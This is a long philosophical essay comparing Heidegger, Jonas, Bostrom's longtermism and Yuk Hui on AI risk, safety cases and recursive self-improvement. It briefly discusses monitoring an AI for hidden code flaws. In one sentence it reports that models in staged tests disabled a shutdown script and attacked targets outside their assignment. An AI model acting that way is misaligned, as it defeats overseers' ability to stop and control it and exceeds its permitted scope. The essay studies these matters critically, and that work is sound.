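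In 2026, AI laboratories propose using safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made oil companies write them for their offshore platforms after explosions destroyed Piper Alpha in 1988 and 167 people died. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four arguments that AI developers could make. A developer could argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that the safeguards around it would prevent one, or that the system would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had earned people's trust. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a review of the safety case before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capability levels.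 Anthropic's 2026 policy relies on risk reports, which do a similar job.

Suppose a company wants an AI to write its software but fears that the AI might hide flaws in the code. Testers instruct a copy of the model to hide flaws, and the company's monitors catch 198 of the 200 flaws. A critic can now raise specific objections, such as that the copy may not have tried as hard as a model with its own reasons would, or that two missed flaws may be too many.

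People can also write safety cases without thinking. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for thirty years. But Haddon-Cave could show where they went wrong because they had put their reasoning in writing.

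A person can share some of Heidegger's unease and still value this work. In his 2024 essays *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that people who fear AI may seek too much control over other minds and over the future, but he also says that much of the issue is technical. People will still need to know whether the monitors work, whatever they conclude about the ethics of control.

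### The objection that control repeats the problem

A Heideggerian can accept that the engineers' methods work and still object to them. The robot's score counts the vase only as a penalty to weigh against two points' worth of speed. The objection is that designers who ask only how to control a machine already assume that the world consists of things to arrange, and that this assumption seems more natural as they get better at answering that question.

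*The Metaphysics We Train* applies this objection to methods that many engineers count as ethical progress. Developers who work on fairness may require that a model's results for two groups differ by no more than a fixed amount, which turns justice into a limit in a calculation. Others train language models on the preferences of anonymous raters, which on this reading produces a machine that speaks in the average voice of the public. Researchers who study how models reach their answers make the calculation easier to see, but don't ask whether calculation is the right approach.

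*The Metaphysics We Train* also gives a mathematical example. A model that must predict a single number, and whose training penalises squared errors, does best by predicting the average. Suppose half the patients with some illness need 2 milligrams of a drug and half need 10. The model predicts 6, which is the wrong dose for both groups. Engineers can fix this with models that represent both groups. The paper acknowledges that such fixes are valuable, but objects that people still appear in them as a probability distribution. Whether this matters depends on what the doctor does next. If she learns that there are two kinds of patient, she has a good reason to examine the one in front of her.

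The practical advice in *The Metaphysics We Train* is closer to engineering than its dismissal of alignment suggests. The paper treats a language model's confident falsehoods as calibration errors and recommends that engineers fix them with better training data, verification and tighter feedback loops. Much alignment research consists of work like this. One of the paper's examples of failure is a triage algorithm that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients. Amodei and his colleagues would say that its designers gave it the wrong objective.

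*The Metaphysics We Train* replies that there is a deeper cause. A manager who lets an algorithm schedule her staff may feel that something is wrong even while the figures improve, and this can make her question the whole exercise. A machine never has that feeling because it cares about nothing. The paper therefore argues that any decision with irreversible stakes must be left to a person who can suffer the consequences. Its conclusion recommends *Gelassenheit* ("releasement"), Heidegger's term for using technical devices without letting them dictate how one thinks.

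Insisting on a human decision-maker raises the alignment problem again. A person can take responsibility for a decision only if the machine waits for her, gives her accurate information and does what she decides. If it misleads her or acts before she decides, her capacity to suffer the consequences does not protect anyone.

### Whether Heidegger offers a procedure

Engineers may complain that Heidegger gives them nothing to do. Li and Hu (2025), in *Heidegger on Freedom and Technology*, find the same complaint among philosophers such as Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, who study particular technologies and fault Heidegger for being too abstract to offer targeted solutions. Heidegger's stated aim was to "prepare a free relationship" to technology, not to offer such solutions. Li and Hu explain that people always understand things within some horizon, a background against which those things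 make sense. A student who uses AI to write an essay, for example, already understands keyboards, search engines and university courses. No horizon is final, and Li and Hu take Heidegger to mean by freedom that people can come to understand the same things within a different one.

Thomson says that demanding an immediately useful answer is a symptom of enframing. This defence is too convenient, because any request for help then counts as evidence for the theory. He is more persuasive about students who cheat with AI. If a school has taught them that education is a way to get the best-paid job for the least work, cheating is rational. Thomson wants schools to teach instead that education develops each student's own abilities, so that they can help with the problems of their time. He expects this to stop cheating before it starts, which is optimistic, since a student who loves her subject may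 still cheat when three essays are due on the same day. But he has identified a cause of cheating that detection software would not address.

Heideggerians can therefore contribute questions to a procedure, even if they don't supply the procedure itself. A company could be required to explain in its safety case why it is building the system at all and who would be better off without it. *The Metaphysics We Train* suggests teaching data scientists about cases where optimisation was the wrong approach from the start. It also cites researchers who defend people's right to have a human review an automated decision, and who involve affected communities in design.

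Thomson's own history suggests that people can limit a technology without changing their understanding of being. He credits generations of activists with building a broad consensus against using nuclear weapons. He adds that governments kept developing the weapons, so the success was partial, but the activists achieved it with a political aim and a fear of something definite.

### Whether he treats all technologies alike

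In a 1949 lecture that became the basis of "The Question Concerning Technology", Heidegger said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as producing corpses in gas chambers or making hydrogen bombs. Under his concept of enframing, a tractor and a death camp share the same essence, so the concept can't help anyone decide which AI systems to build.

Li and Hu describe a dispute over whether Heidegger rejected modern technology altogether. His defenders pointed to rare passages in which he praised it. Feenberg answered that one instance doesn't prove a rule, while Thomson argued that one instance is enough. Thomson's logic is stronger, because a single exception refutes the claim that Heidegger rejected all modern technology, though it doesn't show how to judge other cases.

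Thomson's examples of free use, which include glasses, telescopes, synthesizers and even ChatGPT, offer the beginning of a test. In each case, someone uses a device to bring out something meaningful that they might otherwise have missed. But this test applies to individual uses, while a regulator has to judge systems. The same language model could pass when a historian uses it to explore an unfamiliar archive and fail when her employer uses it to rank the staff.

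*The Metaphysics We Train* says more about what is distinctive about AI. Newton stated his assumptions about nature, so other people could dispute them. A neural network acquires unstated assumptions during training, encoded in millions or billions of numbers that no one can simply read. When such a network is used to recommend videos, its recommendations also change the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

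This answers part of the charge that Heideggerians treat every technology alike, but it also strengthens the engineers' position. If part of the problem is that nobody can read a model's assumptions, researchers who learn to read some of them let people debate those assumptions, as Newton's critics could debate his.

### Extinction and the loss of other ways of seeing

In Heidegger's account, things show up only to people. A society that sees everything as stock might still learn to see differently, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would end every way of seeing, enframing included, and any chance of the recovery he hoped for. His own premises therefore make human survival a condition of everything else he wanted to protect.

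In a 1955 speech in his home town, translated as "Memorial Address", Heidegger said that a far greater danger would threaten once the risk of a third world war had gone, because people might come to accept calculation as the only kind of thinking. He admitted that this claim was strange. It is reasonable if he meant that peace would not be enough, but as a ranking of the two dangers it makes sense only if enframing could be as permanent as extinction.

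Thomson thinks humanity could permanently lose its capacity to see the world in new ways. People might remove it, deliberately or by accident, by editing their descendants' genes. Bostrom could also count this as an existential catastrophe if he agreed that the capacity was an important part of humanity's potential. The two would then disagree about what human potential consists of, but agree that some losses are worse because nobody can undo them.

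Thomson also concedes in a footnote that the worst symptoms might kill the patient while philosophers are still studying the cause. He says that Heidegger gave this too little weight and recommends working on both the symptoms and the cause. But he doesn't count superintelligent AI among the dangerous symptoms. He writes that it is "nowhere in the offing" and connects the fear of it with Christian expectations of the end of the world. The only empirical basis he finds for the fear is that language models sometimes develop abilities nobody planned, as when OpenAI's GPT learned to write code without specific training.

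A religious origin wouldn't show that the fear is mistaken, and Thomson was judging the systems of 2023 and 2024. He sees no evidence that AI systems invent their own ends, but finds it more plausible that they could invent surprising means to the ends people give them. This concession matters more than he allows, because the argument from instrumental convergence requires only that systems could invent such means. Evaluators have since seen models disable a shutdown script and attack targets outside their assignment, though mostly in staged tests. If Thomson counted these behaviors among the symptoms, his advice to work on both levels would support the engineers' attempts to treat them.

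## Jonas's ethics of responsibility and expected-value longtermism

Heidegger said little about why humanity should survive, but Jonas made its survival the first object of responsibility. Bostrom also gives survival priority, but he bases the duty on the number of people who could live in the future, while Jonas models it on what a parent owes a helpless child. The two views can lead to opposite decisions about which risks to take.

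### Why Jonas thought ethics needed a new rule

Jonas's *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. In it, people plough the earth and net the creatures of the sea, but the earth never tires and the sea stays full. Jonas infers that the Greeks thought nature was beyond lasting harm, so dealing with it required skill, not morality. Ethics covered what people did to others who shared their time and place, as in "Love thy neighbour". Nobody blamed a well-meaning person for harm that appeared generations later.

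Jonas thinks modern technology has removed these limits. The effects of many small acts now add up across the planet, and people often can't reverse them. Later generations inherit conditions for which past experience is no guide. People can also change themselves by prolonging life, controlling behaviour with drugs or altering genes. Because the power to act has outgrown the ability to predict, Jonas thinks people have a duty to seek knowledge and to admit ignorance.

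Jonas uses Kant to show what older ethics lacks. Kant told people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws, and his test was whether a principle contradicts itself when everyone follows it. Jonas points out that a person can will, without contradiction, that the present generation should live well and humanity should then end. Kant's rule governs how existing people treat one another, but it doesn't require that humanity continue to exist.

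Jonas therefore adds a new imperative, that the effects of an action must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addresses it mainly to governments, since only collective action has effects on this scale, and he worries that elected governments answer to present interests while the unborn have no lobby. Because of the word "genuine", the imperative requires more than survival. For example, Jonas considers the possibility of electronically pacifying areas of the brain that cause aggression. A population kept calm this way might last for a very long time without satisfying the imperative.

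### Fear and the bad prognosis

In 1972, Jonas doubted that fear could protect the distant future. He thought fear worked against dangers close enough to harm the people who felt it, but not against remote ones, which often begin innocently. In his 1979 book, he answered this doubt by arguing that people have a duty to cultivate fear of remote losses, because they recognise an evil more easily than a good. For example, few people can define human dignity, but most would notice its loss in a society that bred children for particular jobs.

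In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas pairs this heuristics of fear with a rule for conflicting forecasts, which he calls the prevalence of the bad over the good prognosis. He gives several reasons for favoring the bad forecast. A large gamble can fail in many ways and succeed in only a few. Mistakes in evolution were survivable because it moved in small steps, whereas technology moves in large ones. A technical development also gathers momentum, so people are freest to stop it at the beginning. Finally, evolution has produced beings who can judge and take responsibility, and Jonas thinks no improvement would be worth the risk of losing them.

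Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, thinks Jonas's ethics is very different from the precautionary principle, which readers often credit to him. The principle allows governments to restrict a product before scientists have proved it harmful. Regulators who apply it weigh the costs and revise their measures as knowledge improves. Jonas thought that some of the uncertainty would never go away, and that when the worst outcome is bad enough, its mere possibility is sufficient reason to act.

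He also holds that the existence or essence of humanity must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action", a rule quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. Jonas accepts that people gamble with one another's interests whenever they act. A statesman may even risk his whole nation in a war if the alternative is its destruction, but not to make a decent life splendid. When humanity is the patient, Jonas prefers imperfect treatments that ease the illness to a promising cure that might kill the patient.

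### The duty to the newborn

Jonas still had to show why humanity ought to exist, and *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reconstructs his argument. Things can be good or bad only if something exists. Jonas considers this capacity for value valuable in itself and concludes that existence is better than nothing. He then finds a good that demands its own existence in living things, which keep themselves going under a constant threat of death. This demand obliges anyone who can respond to it and has power over the vulnerable creature.

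Jonas's clearest case is a newborn baby, who will die unless someone cares for it. He thinks anyone who looks at the baby can see that they ought to care for it, although it has agreed to nothing and can offer nothing in return. He wanted a duty that doesn't depend on agreement or exchange because future people can't bargain with the present generation either.

As far as we know, only human beings can take responsibility, so responsibility will remain in the world only if people capable of it go on existing. Jonas therefore says that our duty to ensure this is owed to the "Idea of Man" and not to particular future individuals. He doesn't base this duty on their right to happiness, because he considers happiness too uncertain a concept.

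*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel no responsibility towards a newborn, so the intuition may not be universal. Jonas could answer that such people are missing something real, as a colour-blind person misses the difference between red and green. It is harder to explain how a duty to a baby who exists could extend to people who don't. A baby left alone suffers, but people who are never born because humanity has ended do not. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, quotes Jonas's admission that without religion it may be impossible to justify a duty to what doesn't yet exist.

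Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, rejects Jonas's proof that we have a duty to ensure humanity continues, but defends the duty itself. He describes a paradox in the view that we owe future generations only a fair share of resources. On that view, we would fail in our obligation if we left them a depleted world, but could escape it by depleting the world so badly that they were never born. Tiarsmith concludes that we must settle whether humanity ought to continue before asking what we owe future generations.

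He also argues that nobody can consider a moral principle binding and be neutral about whether anyone will be left to follow it. This argument is less convincing than the paradox, because some duties apply only under certain conditions. For example, people must keep the promises they make, but they don't have to make promises just so they can keep them.

### Bostrom's sum

Expected-value longtermists reach a duty to prevent extinction without any claim about newborns or the idea of humanity. They weigh outcomes by their probability, as the planner at the dam did. If people can lower the probability of extinction, the value of doing so is:

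value = *N* × Δ*p* × *v*

Here *N* is the number of future lives that extinction would prevent, Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of extinction, and *v* is the average value of one of those lives.

Bostrom's most cautious estimate of *N*, the number of future lives, leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. He supposes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then save an expected 10<sup>8</sup> lives, or a hundred million. Bostrom writes, as quoted in *Philosophy Against the Present*, that this reduction is worth "at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives". His estimate that includes computer minds is 10<sup>54</sup>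 years of life.

The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill built a general case on calculations like this in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021). They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. Their main estimate of *N* is 10<sup>24</sup>. They suppose that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and that spending $1 billion well would remove a hundredth of that risk. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving a trillion lives. (*Philosophy Against the Present* gives the starting risk as 0.001%, which would yield only ten billion.) Even if *N* is 10<sup>14</sup>, $100 would save a hundred lives in expectation, whereas charities that distribute malaria bednets need several thousand dollars to save one.

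Some longtermists have also ranked people alive today by their effects on the future. *Philosophy Against the Present* quotes Nicholas Beckstead, who concluded in his 2013 dissertation that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries are more innovative and productive. Jonas's imperative doesn't support such a ranking, since it doesn't depend on how much each person contributes to the future.

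### One decision put to both

Suppose humanity faces a 10% chance of extinction this century. A new technology would add one percentage point to that risk because it might fail, but would cut the risk from other sources by two points, perhaps by helping doctors stop engineered pandemics. The total risk would fall to 9%. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, that reduction is worth 10<sup>14</sup> expected lives, so an expected-value longtermist would adopt the technology unless she had a better option.

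Jonas would probably refuse to build the technology, because people would themselves be staking humanity's existence by building it. His exception for the statesman may seem to apply, since they would be trying to avert a disaster and not to enrich themselves, but the technology also resembles the promising cure that might kill the patient. Jonas would look for measures that add no risk, such as better ventilation and stocks of vaccine. A longtermist would welcome these too, but if they removed only half a point of risk and people could not do both, she would still choose the technology.

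Jonas and the longtermist would both reject a technology that raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point and only made people now alive richer. Jonas forbids risking humanity for the sake of improvement. The longtermist would calculate that the expected loss of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives outweighs the comforts gained by some eight billion people.

The disagreement is clearest when the benefit is a larger future. Suppose a technology adds one point of extinction risk and removes none, but would let the survivors settle other planets and so double the number of future lives:

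without it: 0.90 × 10<sup>16</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> lives

with it: 0.89 × (2 × 10<sup>16</sup>) = 1.78 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives

A longtermist who adds up lives should accept the gamble even if the future would be only 1.2% larger. Jonas would refuse it however large the future might be, because he recognises no duty to maximise the number or happiness of future people. He writes that humanity ought to continue "regardless of the distribution of happiness or unhappiness". A million people and a hundred billion people satisfy his imperative equally well, provided they can last and remain capable of responsibility.

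Bostrom's rule of thumb, to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, seems to put him on Jonas's side in this last case. But the two can agree on putting safety first and still disagree about what to keep safe. Bostrom also counts lost potential as a catastrophe, and according to *Philosophy Against the Present*, that includes a failure to colonise space. If staying on Earth is itself a catastrophe, his rule can recommend the gamble that Jonas forbids.

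### Whether Jonas's rule forbids every option

In the first decision, people who refuse the technology still face a 10% chance of extinction. If any possibility of extinction makes an option unacceptable, Jonas's rule forbids both building the technology and refusing it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that they paralyse anyone who applies them consistently.

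Jonas's model of responsibility is a parent's duty to a newborn, who will die if the parent does nothing. A duty based on that case must cover omissions as well as acts, so Jonas can't easily defend his rule by saying that it covers only the risks people create and not those they fail to remove.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more careful version of precaution in 2006. He would have people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when they lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes if they choose anything else. His version makes sense of Jonas's refusal to risk humanity for more comfort. It doesn't settle the case of one point against two, where every option has the same worst outcome and no option is safe.

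Jonas's followers need probabilities to decide that case. They can still give the bad prognosis extra weight, on the grounds that people are likely to underestimate the dangers of a new technology. Suppose half the experts think the technology adds one point of risk and the other half think it adds five. The average is three, more than the two points the technology removes, so the longtermist refuses it as well. If only one expert in ten says five and the other nine say one, the average is 1.4 and the longtermist accepts, though Jonas would presumably still heed the expert who warned of catastrophe.

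In this form, Jonas's rule no longer forbids everything, but it lets the most pessimistic forecaster decide the outcome. That is sensible when the pessimist has noticed a mechanism the others overlooked, but not when someone can always be found to predict disaster, so Jonas would need some way to decide which warnings deserve consideration.

### Tiny probabilities and vast payoffs

Expected-value reasoning has the opposite weakness, because a tiny chance of securing a large enough future can outweigh anything else. Bostrom's 10<sup>54</sup> years of life amount to about 10<sup>52</sup> lives of a hundred years each. A one in 10<sup>40</sup> chance of securing them is worth a trillion lives in expectation, so a planner should prefer that chance to saving a billion people now for certain, if she counts only those billion lives. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to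 give up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

Bostrom illustrated the problem himself in his 2009 paper "Pascal's Mugging". An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he gives the story, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

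Longtermists can answer that the risks they worry about are not tiny. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity has about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. A government that chooses a 9% risk over a 10% risk isn't being fanatical. This answer is weaker for individual donors, because on Greaves and MacAskill's figures a $100 gift lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. Voters also act on very small chances of making a difference, but they can estimate those chances from past election results, whereas donors have no record of past extinctions to consult.

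Some philosophers think that people should accept fanaticism because avoiding it requires accepting something worse. Suppose someone can save a million lives for certain, or ten million with a probability of 99%. The second option seems better. Another tenfold increase for another 1% cut in the probability seems better again. After 2,000 such steps, she has traded a million certain lives for a chance of about one in 500 million of saving vastly more. To avoid this trade, she must either refuse a vastly larger benefit at some step because it is very slightly less likely, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every theory of risk leads to one of these three unattractive results.

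This makes fanaticism a problem for everyone, including Jonas. If the mere possibility of extinction is enough to forbid an action, he gives tiny probabilities even more influence than Bostrom does, since Bostrom weighs them against the benefits. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. On a strict reading of Jonas, that reply wouldn't be enough unless it showed that the probability was exactly zero.

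Critics also doubt the numbers in the calculation. *Philosophy Against the Present* argues that longtermists' probabilities can be arbitrary or reflect the views of whoever chose them, and cites Vaden Masrani's complaint that they lack data. This objection weakens the sums about donations more than the case of one point against two, where the sign of the answer depends only on which risk is larger, not on whether *N* is 10<sup>16</sup> or 10<sup>54</sup>.

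Both views could also tempt people to use force. The same essay reports a warning from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that people might justify violence or severe limits on freedom as ways to prevent existential risk. Jonas's critics have accused him of sympathy for authoritarian government because he thought an autocracy might more easily impose the sacrifices that survival requires. But his imperative contains a partial safeguard, since it protects genuine human life, which people under total control might not have.

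### Direct comparisons

Few writers have compared Jonas with the people who now warn of extinction from AI. *The Threat of Extinction and the Value of Humanity* (2024), a paper for the American Academy of Religion's annual meeting, rereads his book in light of their warnings. It contrasts him with Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick, two analytic philosophers who have defended concern for future generations. It argues that their reasons are weak because other concerns can outweigh them, whereas the duty Jonas describes doesn't depend on how good future lives will be.

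The paper also criticises Jonas on this point. He infers from the mere capacity for value that existence is better than nothing, but a world of endless suffering has that capacity too, and may be worse than nothing. The paper concludes that Jonas can't remain neutral about whether human life is good on balance.

If future lives would be bad on average, *v* is negative and the expected-value formula implies that preventing extinction does harm. Jonas avoids this uncomfortable conclusion only by requiring humanity to continue even if unhappiness always outweighs happiness. The paper finds his moral psychology more convincing than his metaphysics. It suggests that parents' sense of responsibility for a particular child can widen into concern for human beings in general, and that analytic discussions of future generations have become too impersonal to explain why anyone would care.

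Przybylska-Czajkowska's Polish study *Longtermism and Ethics* (2023) treats longtermism as a radical view of collective responsibility for the future. She mentions Jonas's book as an earlier treatment of the same issues, but says that a detailed comparison would need a separate text. Her own analysis starts from the Polish philosopher Roman Ingarden's account of responsibility, to which she adds a distinction between being responsible *for* something and being responsible *to* someone. A guardian, for example, is responsible for a child's safety and responsible to the child's parents. This distinction helps locate the difficulty in Jonas's ethics. He says clearly what people are responsible for, but the only thing he can name that they are responsible to is an idea.

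The English edition of Jonas's *Memoirs* describes him as a media celebrity in Germany, whom interviewers pursued and church academies invited throughout the 1980s. When German speakers discussed how to translate "longtermism", they considered referring to Jonas or to Dieter Birnbacher, a utilitarian philosopher who has written on responsibility for future generations. One participant had read Jonas at school and wished more people knew of him, but opposed referring to him in the translation. The participant argued that Jonas defended a specific theory close to Kant's and wanted future people to have acceptable lives, not the best possible ones. A reference to Birnbacher would instead encourage the mistaken belief that all longtermists are utilitarians. The participant added that the choice might not matter much, since almost nobody would remember where the German word came from.

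## Yuk Hui on recursivity, cosmotechnics and the singularity

Ellul, Heidegger, Horkheimer and Jonas died decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong who works mainly with German and French texts, has written about it directly. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Yuk Hui Publishes New Book Kant Machine*, he studied computer engineering in Hong Kong before writing his doctorate in London under the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler. He has probably written more directly than any other living continental philosopher about the singularity, the predicted point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and people can no longer foresee or control what follows. He takes self-changing machines as seriously as alignment writers do, but thinks that people who predict a singularity mistake one culture's history of technology for everybody's future.

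### From the clock to the recursive machine

People who say that a computer only follows instructions often picture something like a clock, in which each gear turns the next. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023), Hui calls this linear causality and points out that a watch stops when one gear fails. He finds the same picture in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. People outside believe he understands Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise handle symbols without understanding them. Hui replies that the man works like an eighteenth-century automaton and today's machines don't. But Searle could give the man rules for rewriting his rule book, and the man still wouldn't understand Chinese. Hui's reply shows that the room is a poor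 model of current machines, but it leaves open whether they understand anything.

Hui traces a different picture back to Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790). Kant distinguished between applying a known rule and looking for one that fits the case at hand. A postal clerk who looks up the price of a parcel is applying a known rule. A doctor who sees several patients with unfamiliar symptoms has to look for a rule, which Kant called reflective judgement. She guesses at a pattern, tries it on the next patient and revises it. Kant also thought that living things have a circular order. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics* (2017), Hui recalls Kant's example of a tree, whose parts keep one another alive, so none is simply the first in a chain of causes.

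Hegel made this circular movement into a general account of thought. A mind meets something that contradicts what it believed, works the contradiction into a richer view, and returns to itself changed. Frisch (2022) explains in *Hegel and AGI* that Hui considers this logic totalising because it absorbs every difference and leaves nothing outside the system. Hui also cites the German philosopher Gotthard Günther, who argued in the 1950s that cybernetics had realised Hegel's logic in machines.

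A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature its heater has produced and turns the heater on or off accordingly, so the effect of one step becomes a cause of the next. Wiener claimed in 1948 that feedback machines had made the old quarrel between mechanists and vitalists pointless. The vitalists, such as the French philosopher Henri Bergson, had held that mechanical causes could not explain life.

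Recursivity is Hui's general name for these loops. In an interview with Geert Lovink, *On Recursivity and Contingency*, he compares it to a spiral, which repeats but deviates from itself each time round. His example from programming is a function that calls itself:

f(x) = f(x − 1) + a

To compute f(3), the program must first compute f(2), which requires f(1), and so on down to a starting value. If f(0) is 2 and a is 5, f(3) is 17. Hui was drawn to recursion as a student because a few lines of code could solve a problem that would otherwise need many.

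Contingency, the other half of Hui's account, is anything a process meets that it did not have to, such as noise or an accident. Suppose a flood closes a bridge. A delivery firm with a fixed timetable still sends its vans to the bridge, while a route planner that learns from delays finds another road, which may turn out to be quicker. Hui told Lovink that accidents can wreck a linear system but enrich a recursive one. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, which summarises a July 2026 interview, he compares the clock with a spider that loses two legs, regains its balance and walks on.

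Hui therefore says that computers are "becoming organic". He doesn't mean that they are becoming human, and he thinks flesh and blood would only limit them. The distinction between mechanical and organic machines is less sharp than it sounds. He counts the steam engine as mechanical but admits that James Watt already used feedback in it, and a computer still stops if someone cuts the power.

### Cosmotechnics and technodiversity

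Hui uses the idea of cosmotechnics, which he defines as "the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities", to argue that there have been several histories of technology. Recursivity by itself would fit a single worldwide history, since engineers anywhere can build a feedback loop. He starts from two claims that seem to contradict each other. One is that technology is universal, since people everywhere use tools to extend their bodies and store their memories. The other is that each culture's picture of the cosmos enables some techniques and constrains others. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), he keeps both claims by treating universality as only one dimension of technology.

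His main example is China. In the 2020 interview *Singularity vs. Daoist Robots*, he explains that classical Chinese thinkers paired *dao*, the way or order that runs through all things, with *qi*, a tool or utensil. They considered the two inseparable, so a good tool had to fit the order of heaven and earth. In the West, he says, instrumental reason drove technology, and people made tools to overcome nature. He sees the contrast most clearly in medicine. Western doctors treat the body as a mechanism, while traditional Chinese doctors try to restore its harmony, which they describe with the same vocabulary of yin, yang and the five elements that Chinese thinkers applied to the cosmos.

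Hui illustrates cosmotechnics with a clock tower that the official Su Song built in the eleventh century. Cosmology explains why the imperial court wanted the tower better than it explains how the mechanism worked. The court read the sky for signs about its right to rule, and the tower turned a model of the heavens. A European clockmaker could have understood its waterwheel, escapement and chain drive.

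Hui calls for technodiversity, meaning many ways of understanding and developing technology, alongside diversity of species and of thought. He wants people to take over modern technology, including AI, and give it other purposes, which he describes as putting new frames around Heidegger's enframing. He doesn't ask anyone to give up modern science.

### The singularity as an end-of-the-world story

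Hui argues that Western countries spread their technology through trade and conquest, and that people then began to rank every society on one line of progress, measured against Western modernity. In his view, people who expect an "intelligence explosion" or a superintelligence are describing the end of this line. Hui names the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as transhumanists who want a single global system, and he calls the singularity "quintessentially Western".

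Hui connects the singularity with Christian expectations about the end of time. He draws on Karl Löwith, who argued in 1949 that modern philosophers of history had kept the Christian belief in a final goal and taken God out of it. He then turns to Löwith's critic Hans Blumenberg, who thought this sort of explanation hides what is new about the modern age. Hui makes the same complaint about AI, arguing that people who see it as the apocalypse stop asking what kind of machine it is.

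He also traces the fear to a change in how people work with machines. Trains and aeroplanes once frightened people too, but few now expect them to escape control. Hui follows the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who held that artisans organised their own work and their tools depended on them, whereas information machines organise the work themselves. People who still think of themselves as the centre then feel the machine has taken their place. Technology companies encourage this feeling by announcing the end of one job after another and building products to match, which Hui calls a self-fulfilling prophecy.

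In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. Three months later, Hui proposed suspending the habit of picturing machines as imitation humans and treating them instead as prostheses that help their users realise their own potential. He also asked people to study how machines fit into different ways of life, and to stop thinking of history as a path to an apocalypse. His 2019 essay applies the physics definition of acceleration to technology. Acceleration is a change in velocity, which includes direction as well as speed, so a car rounding a bend at a steady speed is accelerating. Technology could likewise accelerate by changing direction.

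These arguments work best against people who present the singularity as destiny. They are weaker against Bostrom, because the danger he describes could arise even if history has no goal. A single laboratory could cause it by building a sufficiently capable machine with the wrong aims, and other cultures' technologies wouldn't protect anyone from that machine unless they included a defence. Diversity could still limit smaller failures, as it does in farming, where a disease that kills one variety of potato may spare another. If most hospitals and banks relied on the same model, they would share its faults.

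Hui's position on the singularity depends on which meaning he has in mind. In 2023 he called it a myth, and a harmful one when people present it as the near future, because machines reflect only formally and can't yet deal with content. He doesn't say what would show that a machine was dealing with content, so nobody can check the claim against later systems. But Frisch reports that Hui considers the singularity the big problem of our time when it means a worldwide technical system that unifies all thinking and takes over the work of knowing. This danger is closer to Heidegger's concern than to Bostrom's, and it could arrive without superintelligence.

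### Recursive self-improvement

Alignment writers have a narrower loop in mind, recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In the usual version, which Frisch gives, a machine that could do any intellectual task a person can do could also write programs, including its own. The improved machine would be better at making improvements, and each generation would appear sooner than the last, until one of them was a superintelligence.

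This is a recursive process in Hui's sense, since each round starts from the output of the last. In both accounts, the makers can't fully specify the result in advance. Hui also says that a linear machine could not speed up its reasoning exponentially without radically better hardware, which suggests that a recursive one might.

But a process can be recursive without exploding. Hui's own programming example adds the same amount at every step. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1 on some scale, and compare three rules for what each generation does:

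| Rule | Ability after ten generations | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 each time | 11 | Steady growth |
| Multiply by 1.5 each time | About 58 | Faster and faster growth |
| Add 1, then half as much each time | Just under 3 | Levels off at 3 |

The time each generation takes matters as much. If the first takes a year and every later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number would in theory fit into two years. In practice, chips, electricity and the time experiments take would limit researchers. Hui's account contains no rates or measurements of this kind, so it can't show which rule applies. He asks what recursive machines do to human thought, and the rate matters less for that question.

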